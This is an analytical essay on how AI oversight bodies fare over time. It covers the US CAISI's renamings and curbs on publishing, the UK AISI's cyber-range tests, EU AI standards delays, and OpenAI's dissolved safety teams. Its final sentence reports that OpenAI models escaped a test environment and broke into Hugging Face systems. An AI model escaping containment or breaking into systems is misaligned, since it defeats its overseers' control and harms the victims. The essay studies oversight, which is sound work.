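The same group later studied the subject with more data. University of Antwerp's *Repetitive reform* lists a 2019 article that followed organisations over time to study the damage from intense sequences of reform, and a 2020 article that links repeated restructuring to greater attention to political signals. If that link holds, a body that ministers keep reorganising would pay more attention to the ministers, perhaps at the expense of the technology.

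### How often does replacement happen?

Famous cases are a misleading guide to how often failed regulators are replaced, because rewriting a regulator's procedures doesn't make news the way abolishing it does. Of the five regulators in the table, three ended and another changed its name. Suppose governments replace 10 out of every 100 failed regulators and reform the other 90. If historians write about eight of the replacements but only nine of the reforms, replacements will make up almost half of the cases they describe.

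The FAA underwent a kind of reform that people forget. Like the AEC, it once had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. After a 1996 crash in Florida, Congress rewrote the agency's statutory duties to address this conflict, and the FAA kept operating.

The statistical studies of US agencies can't show how often failed agencies are replaced rather than reformed, because they record which agencies ended but not which had failed. There is a fuller count of how often governments give up on international organisations, although it too includes endings of every kind. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ended by 2015, at an average age of 23.

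A successor took over from 61 of these organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by an existing one. Member states dissolved 58 without a successor, and 48 faded away. Formal successors therefore replaced 28% of the organisations that ended, or 11% of all those founded. The figures exclude minor changes, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted an organisation as continuing if it only changed its name or moved its headquarters. She counted the Union of American Republics as surviving when it became the Organization of American States in 1948, but counted the League of Nations as ending and the United Nations as its successor.

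Technical and scientific organisations, the kind closest to a standards or testing body, were less likely to end than most. Their hazard of ending was about 40% lower than that of economic organisations, or about 53% lower if successions and mergers count as survival. When they did end, their work was more likely to continue elsewhere than that of other types. This makes sense if states still need common measurements or telephone standards even when they are unhappy with the organisation that provides them.

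Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states might found a new organisation instead of reforming the old one because reform may need the consent of members who benefit from the existing rules, whereas a successor lets the others negotiate afresh. She offers this as a hypothesis for further study. It would not apply to most national regulators, since a parliament that can abolish an agency can usually amend its mandate too.

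These endings do not show that selection removes poor performers either. Terminations peaked around the world wars, and *What Kills International Organizations?* also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. Large organisations are particularly hard to end, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* found only 21 that had ended since 1815.

Some old organisations survived upheaval by changing who controlled them. After the First World War, the Allies expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the commission that managed shipping on the Danube, but kept the commission itself. It had its own ships, courts and income, and the Allies could not easily have rebuilt its knowledge of the river.

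### Private regulators where states are slow

If governments don't reform or replace a failing regulator in time, someone else may set up a new one alongside it. In *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, Abbott, Green and Keohane study private transnational regulators, which campaign groups or businesses set up to write and monitor rules across borders. The Forest Stewardship Council, for instance, sets standards for sustainable forestry and certifies wood that meets them. It began when there were no binding international rules on sustainable forest management.

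Abbott and colleagues expect a fast-changing environment to favour private regulators over intergovernmental organisations, because private regulators are easier to set up. An intergovernmental organisation needs agreement among states about money, votes and powers, so its founders invest heavily in a few organisations, which are slow to start but stable. A small group can set up a private regulator quickly and cheaply, without asking any government. Many of these regulators may fail, but new ones can appear wherever a gap opens.

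They used climate policy to test whether the argument was plausible. States voted in 2001 to create a fund to help poor countries adapt to climate change, and the fund approved its first project in 2010. States proposed a larger Green Climate Fund in 2009 but had not officially pledged any money to it when the paper was written, around 2014. Meanwhile, researchers had counted between 60 and 75 transnational climate initiatives, almost all founded since 2000 and most of them private or partly private.

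The contrast is striking, but it compares funds that had to raise and distribute public money with bodies that mostly wrote voluntary rules. Abbott and colleagues also chose climate policy because their theory was likely to work there, and they did not measure how many private regulators had closed. The abstract of the published article, *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016), likewise presents the climate evidence as a test of plausibility. *How Did Environmental Governance Become Complex?* objects that ecological accounts of world politics focus on competition and overlook how organisations help one another grow. Abbott and colleagues allow for some of this, since they describe private regulators that gain authority by adapting public rules for companies to use.

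A private regulator can start work quickly, but it cannot compel companies to follow its rules. They can ignore them or choose a rival with easier ones, and private verifiers of AI would have the same problem. A government can change that without founding its own agency, as Britain's did in forestry. The Forest Stewardship Council competes with a scheme that grew out of the timber industry, and both wanted the British government to accept their certificates when it bought wood. When the government decided that the industry scheme was not transparent enough, the scheme had to change how it governed itself.

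## What has happened to the government AI safety institutes?

In 2023 Britain and the United States each founded a small institute to test advanced AI, rather than leaving the testing to private bodies or an existing regulator. The EU gave this work to a new office inside the European Commission.

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared how quickly the institutes started work, counting from the day each announced its senior leaders. The British institute published its first progress report after 81 days. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety after 74 days. After more than 104 days, the EU AI Office, which was built from existing Commission structures, still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. This fits Hannan and Freeman's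 view that founding a body can be quicker than converting one. Singapore is a counterexample, since it also built on an existing programme but had already tested a frontier model.

### Three names for the American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, with $10 million in funding for 2024/25. No act of Congress set out its duties, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

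The first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described this as a plan to "reform" the agency, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a new name for the same core mission.

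The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. But the Commerce Department said it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. An official then said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News'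 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The centre's freedom to publish also shrank. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In an executive order on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its evaluations (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

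The halt was only partial at first. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The same month, the centre and Britain's AISI issued a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) objected that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had asked for such research. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

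The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, came from a wider relabelling of AI. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI on 29 September. NIST also retitled its long-standing general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). In 2025 NIST had described the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same description with "SI" in place of "AI".

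A change in who directs the centre's staff may matter more than its name. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump picked the four in October and that the new force has no statutory authority. About a week later, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House's involvement began at about the time Burns was removed.

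In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain prominence and money from being closer to the president. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

### Testing without influence

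The centre's technical work seems to have survived most of this. Two people familiar with the work told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, and Christiano was still its head of AI safety. The centre also worked quickly. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and the centre published its assessment 31 days later.

The rest of the update cycle failed. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall knew about its technical capabilities. But presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members fought over the decision, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. According to Transformer, this happened because nobody in the federal government or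 at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

Outsiders now find it harder to judge what replaced the centre's public reports. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. Participating developers let the government see such models up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

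### Reform or replacement?

The American institute counts as ended under some coding rules but not others, as the National Archives did in 1949. The table applies four of the rules described earlier.

| Rule for an ending | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of legal identity or most staff (the definition used here) | Reform | Reform, unless many more staff have left than reports suggest |
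| New name, location and functions together (Lewis) | Survives, because it stayed in NIST | Survives while it stays in NIST |
| The same, plus new personnel and organisation (Carpenter and Lewis) | Survives | Survives |
| New name, organisation chart and leadership (the New Deal study) | Survives, with a new name and leadership but the same place in NIST | Close to an ending |

Both changes are better described as reforms. The centre never had a legal identity separate from NIST's, so this judgement depends mainly on what happened to its staff, and the evidence is incomplete because the Associated Press mentions departures but doesn't say how many. If the White House formally took over the centre, that would count under the New Deal rule as the death of an agency barely three years old, even if the same people went on running the same tests.

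In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) considered a text meant to protect the centre. It would require the Commerce Department to "establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. If Congress passed it and the current staff moved to the new center, some researchers would count one institute as ended and another as founded. That would be an equally odd result, because the law would have made the body much harder to close.

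None of these rules describes what happened in June 2026, when the most sensitive part of the centre's work went to security agencies but the centre remained. The government gave the agencies this new task in response to models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. In most earlier cases, an agency ended while its function continued. The centre's mission still includes "unclassified evaluations", and Reuters reports that it has a role in testing models before deployment.

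The case also fits poorly with Hannan and Freeman's ranking of core features, in which mission is the hardest to change. Lutnick rewrote this institute's mission in a press statement, and it now includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Authority over the staff has shifted towards the White House, and the findings increasingly benefit officials rather than the public. Testing methods, which the theory ranks as easier to change, seem to have changed little. One explanation is that staff and supporters normally keep a mission from changing, but a small unit in a department has whatever mission its minister gives it.

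### How likely was it to survive?

Boin and colleagues' hazard ratios, 3.15 for a small budget and 1.56 for each step towards a weaker legal origin, give a rough idea of how exposed the American centre is. Compared with a larger agency founded by statute, a small body has a hazard of

3.15 × 1.56² ≈ 7.7 times, if an executive order created it (two steps down)

3.15 × 1.56³ ≈ 12 times, if a departmental order created it (three steps down)

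The average hazard in that study was 1.5% a year. Larger agencies with a statute must have had a lower hazard than that, so the table uses baselines of 0.5% and 1%.

| Yearly hazard of a larger statutory agency | Body | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Larger, by statute | 99% | 95% |
| 0.5% | Small, by executive order | 89% | 68% |
| 0.5% | Small, by departmental order | 83% | 54% |
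| 1% | Larger, by statute | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | Small, by executive order | 79% | 45% |
| 1% | Small, by departmental order | 68% | 28% |

Even under the baseline with the lowest survival rate, about two thirds of such bodies last three years, so the American centre's survival so far is weak evidence that it is secure. Ten-year survival estimates depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and nobody knows which one is right.

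A more basic flaw in the calculation is that the study excluded units inside departments, such as the centre. Lewis's data included such units and gave an average hazard of 3.9%, so the true risk may be higher, although his different definition of an ending accounts for some of the gap. The ratios are also imprecise: the combined factor is about 3 if both are at the bottom of their approximate 95% ranges, and about 42 if both are at the top. Those extremes are unlikely to occur together, but 8 to 12 is a much narrower range than the data can support. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that a small budget raises the risk by the same factor whatever an agency's legal origin.

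### The British institute

AISI has no statute of its own either. It started in April 2023 as a taskforce under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, then became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director.

The UK institute also survived a change of government in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. CFG noted at the time that Sunak's strong support had allowed the institute to move fast. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for companies building the most advanced models, so the new government had no obvious reason to close the body that tested those models.

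The two institutes differ most visibly in funding. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's budget. Transformer puts the American total at about $15 million for 2026, because the centre also received a $10 million loan spread over two years, and reports that AISI gets almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times the staff. In 2024 it already had a commitment to maintain its yearly funding until 2030, whereas Congress decides the American centre's funding every year.

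AISI seems to get more from its access to companies than the American centre does. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Companies choose what to put in these documents, so the centre may have found problems that nobody published. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The American centre's critics worry about its closeness to the president, but AISI's closeness to the prime minister seems to have given it influence without stopping it from publishing. That closeness may still harm AISI eventually, because closeness to the president protected the New Deal agencies only while they were young.

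AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that AI models try to break into, are a good measure of how fast it updates its methods. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. By December, AISI had results from a much harder network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models compromised this network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

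The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A repeat without the error might give somewhat lower success rates. The new range still separated one generation of models from the next, but it then stopped distinguishing between the best models. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models could handle would have grown a little over threefold between April and December. AISI produced a harder test in that time, which is fast for a public body but was only just fast enough.

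AISI has continued to publish while changing its basic technology from written questions to simulated networks. This counts against a strong version of inertia theory, although AISI is young and, according to the theory, young organisations change more easily.

### The EU office and the international network

The EU AI Office opened in 2024 with €46.5 million from existing budgets. Its powers come from the AI Act, so unlike the other two, it can help enforce the law against the companies it examines. CFG thought this made it a poor safety institute, because a regulator may find it harder to win companies' trust and has many duties besides research. The brief suggested leaving the science to a separate institution.

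The Act gives the powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office, a part of one of its departments. The Commission could reorganise the office without asking the European Parliament to change the law, and it would keep the powers. The centre at NIST has no such powers, so none would remain if an American administration closed it.

A statute can still change with the politics around it. The EU has already amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed parts of the law and added a prohibition. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, eight of which became illegal in February 2025. The ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect 22 months later, in December 2026.

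The international network has the weakest legal basis. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form it to promote safe AI development, and each could interpret that aim as it liked. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so "safety" disappeared from that name too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who studied international organisations, did not count a new name alone as an ending. Her finding that technical organisations last longer than most is mildly encouraging, though she studied formal organisations and this is a loose network. The joint test of Kimi K3, seven months after the renaming, suggests that practical cooperation between the British and American bodies had survived both that change and the turmoil in Washington.

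### Youth, money, law or politics?

The British and American institutes both date from 2023, so their age cannot explain why they have fared so differently. It may make both vulnerable, though, because new organizations tend to fail more often than established ones, a pattern known as the liability of newness. Carpenter and Lewis found that closures peak at five years, an age neither institute has reached.

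Money explains more, because an institute with several times the staff can build better tests, and the larger institute has published more findings. But the American allocation was already $10 million in 2024/25, when the institute was hiring well-known researchers, and the loan has since raised the total. Since the budget did not fall, it cannot explain why the centre lost its directors and its freedom to publish in 2026, and more money might not restore either. The text before the House committee would raise funding to $20 million, the most that House appropriators would allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors, which would change its authority as well as its size.

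Between April and November 2026, the American administration changed the centre's director, publishing, name and reporting line. It didn't need a vote in Congress because the centre had no basis in statute. British ministers could do much the same to AISI, but they have left it free to publish unwelcome results. Legal footing therefore can't explain the difference between the two bodies, although it does explain why the EU's powers would be harder to remove than either institute.

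Politics is the best of the four explanations. It fits the timing and, in Burns's case, the reported motive. But it is hard to test, because almost anything a government does to an agency is political, and three bodies are too few to separate the effect of politics from that of their other differences. For instance, most of the companies that AISI tests are foreign, so British ministers have less at stake when it criticises a company's model.

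Another possibility is that oversight moved to more powerful officials because of what the technology could do. Once models could break into well-defended networks, any president might have wanted the NSA and White House staff in charge, and a $10 million unit in a measurement agency would have struggled to keep control. There are signs of the same pressure in Britain, where AISI has "Security" in its name and a former intelligence official as interim director. If this explanation is right, a friendlier administration would treat the American centre more politely but would not necessarily give it back its decision-making power.

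AISI's record also doesn't show that enough money makes a body without a statute safe. It has survived a change of government, but that change didn't bring in ministers hostile to its work. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, and that could change the government again.

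## Can standards bodies write AI standards in time?

A standards body has to win agreement from companies, governments and campaign groups before it can publish a standard, while a testing institute can publish a finding as soon as its own staff agree on it. The EU has nonetheless made part of its AI Act depend on standards that were unfinished when the law passed.

### How a European standard is made

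Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. For instance, it requires their providers to run a quality management system, and a standard specifies what that system must contain.

The European Commission described most of the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In outline:

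1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend without drafting.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment.
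4. National standards bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard has no legal effect until the last step, when the presumption of compliance begins. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance another way, which is more complex and costly, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards. Each standard covers only its own subject, so a company that follows the standard on quality management gains no presumption that its cybersecurity complies.

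The slowest part is reaching consensus. Drafters are expected to keep working on a text while an important party still opposes a substantial part of it, though consensus doesn't require unanimity. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. With 10 parties, the chance that all of them accept is about 35%, so agreement takes about three rounds on average. With 20 parties, the chance falls to about 12% and the average rises to about eight rounds. Real parties bargain and learn between rounds, which helps, but a bigger committee still has more people who can delay a text. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

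### Forty-one months to the first standard

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the request, and the other standards were still in development.

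METR estimates that the length of the software tasks AI models can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the update-cycle formula gives about 740-fold growth over 41 months, for example from one minute to about twelve hours. METR's slower rate for its whole series, a doubling every 197 days, gives about 80-fold growth. The larger figure assumes that the trend held throughout, which is hard to confirm for the newest models.

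Even if CEN and CENELEC had delivered the standards in April 2025 as asked, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about 40-fold between the request and delivery. Fewer than half of the doublings in task length since the request came after that deadline.

This probably affects EN 18286 little, because the standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, which depend little on what models can do. The cybersecurity standard is much more exposed, because both attacks and defences change with the models. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that it was still a draft in July 2026.

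The public enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dates from October 2025. It took 29 months to get from the request to this draft, and another 12 to complete the enquiry, approval and the Commission's checks.

### A new procedure under the old principle

In October 2025, after the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then leave comments from the enquiry for the standard's next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first came out. The boards wanted the standards available by the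 last quarter of 2026.

This is roughly what structural inertia theory predicts. The boards changed their procedures, which are peripheral, and reaffirmed consensus, which is core because it is part of their form of authority. But this is weak evidence for the theory, since the adaptation view predicts the same outcome. The boards also had a good reason to keep consensus. Companies are more willing to use a standard that their own industry agreed to, and that agreement helps make legislators comfortable giving the standard legal effect.

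Some committee members thought the change went deeper. They warned, according to the law firm CMS, that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. They had a point, because if a handful of experts settle the wording and everyone else comments afterwards, those experts gain power even though the written principle of consensus is unchanged.

It is too early to say whether the measures worked. EN 18286 completed formal approval on 11 June 2026, nearly six months before its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But its draft was already about to enter the enquiry when the boards acted, so its early approval doesn't show whether the drafting group helped. The boards had hoped to have the other requested standards ready in the fourth quarter, and none had legal effect by late October.

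Deferring comments to the next version may be the most useful of the changes, because companies can use the first version while the committee writes the second.

### Who can see the drafting?

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, before the boards acted. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public cannot see who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes.

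The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It cited a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The survey is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't check it without a list of members and their employers. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time standards work can do far more than one who attends in the evenings.

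CEN and CENELEC defended the October measures on similar grounds, saying that the working groups would see every draft before the enquiry, the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders, and the measures were temporary. These assurances address concerns about access to finished drafts, but they do less for people who wanted to shape the first wording, which later commenters often find hard to change.

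The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and suggested how.

Speed and openness do not always conflict. According to the Commission, the length of standards work and the cost of taking part are among the main difficulties for groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including AI. A large company can more easily send someone to three years of meetings than a union or a charity can. A shorter process could therefore help the weaker participants,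 if it cut back on repeated meetings and not on the chance to comment.

### Postponing the law

The late standards also delayed the law that relied on them. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble lists the delayed standards among the reasons why complying with the AI Act had become more burdensome than expected. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Most of the Act's high-risk rules will therefore apply more than six years after the Commission proposed it in 2021.

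The Commission's original proposal was more flexible (Niestadt 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The rules for stand-alone systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or in December 2027 at the latest. Two telecoms associations wanted a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates, and the dates in the final timetable, December 2027 and August 2028, match those it proposed.

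A start date that depends on when the standards are finished can reward early delivery, but it also gives companies on the drafting committee a reason to prolong the work. A fixed date removes that reason but rules out an early start, and legislators can still postpone it again.

Civil society groups opposed reopening the Act at all, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. The Omnibus may not have bought much. If the cybersecurity draft of July 2026 needs the same 12 months as EN 18286 to gain legal effect, companies will have about five months to apply it before the duties begin.

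### Faster ways to write rules

None of these standards covers general-purpose models themselves, such as GPT or Gemini. The Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. If it made the request in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, that standard would arrive in June 2030.

The EU has relied on a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts started work on it with about a thousand participants in September 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Even this was about ten weeks later than the AI Act required.

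In the United States, NIST began consulting on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published it in January 2023. After an executive order in October 2023 set a deadline, NIST wrote a supplement on generative AI in about nine months. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC use a consensus process like the European one, and ISO's normal schedules allow 18 to 36 months from approving a project to publishing the standard.

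The table compares these instruments, using METR's 131-day doubling time throughout as a common yardstick.

| Instrument | Time taken | Growth in task length | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | 41 months | 740-fold | Presumption of compliance for quality management |
| ISO/IEC standard, normal schedule | 18–36 months | 18- to 330-fold | None, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| NIST framework | 18 months | 18-fold | None, voluntary |
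| EU Code of Practice | 9 months | 4-fold | Voluntary, helps to show compliance but gives no presumption |
| NIST generative AI supplement | 9 months | 4-fold | None, voluntary |

The quicker instruments consulted at least as many people, but participants could only comment, not block, so the drafters could decide when the work was finished. The drawback was mainly legal, since companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did. This matters less because the duties behind the Code bind every provider of general-purpose models, including those that don't sign. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026.

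A document written by a single agency is also easier for politicians to change. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. A government that wanted to do the same to a European standard would have to persuade a committee made up largely of experts from other countries.

Borrowing a finished standard could save time. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023, only seven months after the Commission's request. But the Commission concluded that this standard could not support the AI Act's quality management rules, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". Management standards of this kind largely concern risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act concerns harm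 to people's health, safety and rights.

### Missing science or inertia?

Smith attributes the delay partly to the need for consensus, but also to the complexity of the subject, limited resources, a tight timetable and requests for standards in areas with no established state of the art. If the last three matter most, the delay is weak evidence of inertia, because any organisation would have struggled.

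The timetable was tight. The drafters had spent 14 months working towards a law that was still changing, and when the EU published the final AI Act in July 2024, they had nine months left before their first deadline. The order in which the standards are arriving also fits Smith's account. Quality management, where other industries offer plenty of models, came first, and cybersecurity for AI systems is taking longer.

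The Commission can publish guidance without consensus among outside experts, yet it missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that officials wanted more time to take in feedback, and that this was the second deadline they had missed.

The same standards system moved faster for another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products. The Commission requested standards for it in early 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That is about 21 months from request to publication, compared with 38 for EN 18286. The decades of established practice in cybersecurity may explain the difference, but one pair of standards can't rule out other explanations.

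Cement, which is on Smith's own list of earlier delays, is harder for his view to explain. Europe's main cement standard has been under revision for over a decade, and immature science can't be the reason. Consumer groups were also criticising the standards system before the AI deadlines passed. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) says the system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades but is ill-equipped for newer problems like AI.

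The response to the delay looks more like inertia than the delay itself does. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The last problem resembles the cascades Hannan and colleagues described, since changing the risk management standard can force changes in several others. CEN and CENELEC took another eight months to adopt their exceptional measures, and by then both deadlines had passed.

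The timetable and the immature science probably explain most of why the first deadline was missed, but not why a finished draft still needed 12 months to gain legal effect. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about sevenfold in that time, so better science alone would not make this process fast enough for rules that depend closely on what models can do.

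## Do company safety teams adapt or get dissolved?

A company safety team can change too easily because a few executives can create, merge or dissolve it in a day without outside consent, whereas a standards committee changes slowly because many outsiders have to agree. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams this way.

### Four teams at OpenAI

| Team | Began | Ended | Length of life | Where people and tasks went |
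|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Both leaders left, other staff joined other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear | Economists went to the chief economist, the rest to several teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | Seven staff joined other teams |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, disputed | 33 months, if it ended | Senior staff in existing teams took over each risk |

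OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within a year, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI then broke up this team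 too and made Achiam "chief futurist". The two teams closed about 16 months apart, and by August 2026 Achiam had left the company. Someone at OpenAI may still be working on the projects that Brundage's team handed over, but an outsider would struggle to find out who.

Preparedness came closest to being an oversight body in the sense used here, because its job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. OpenAI (2023) announced it in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models.

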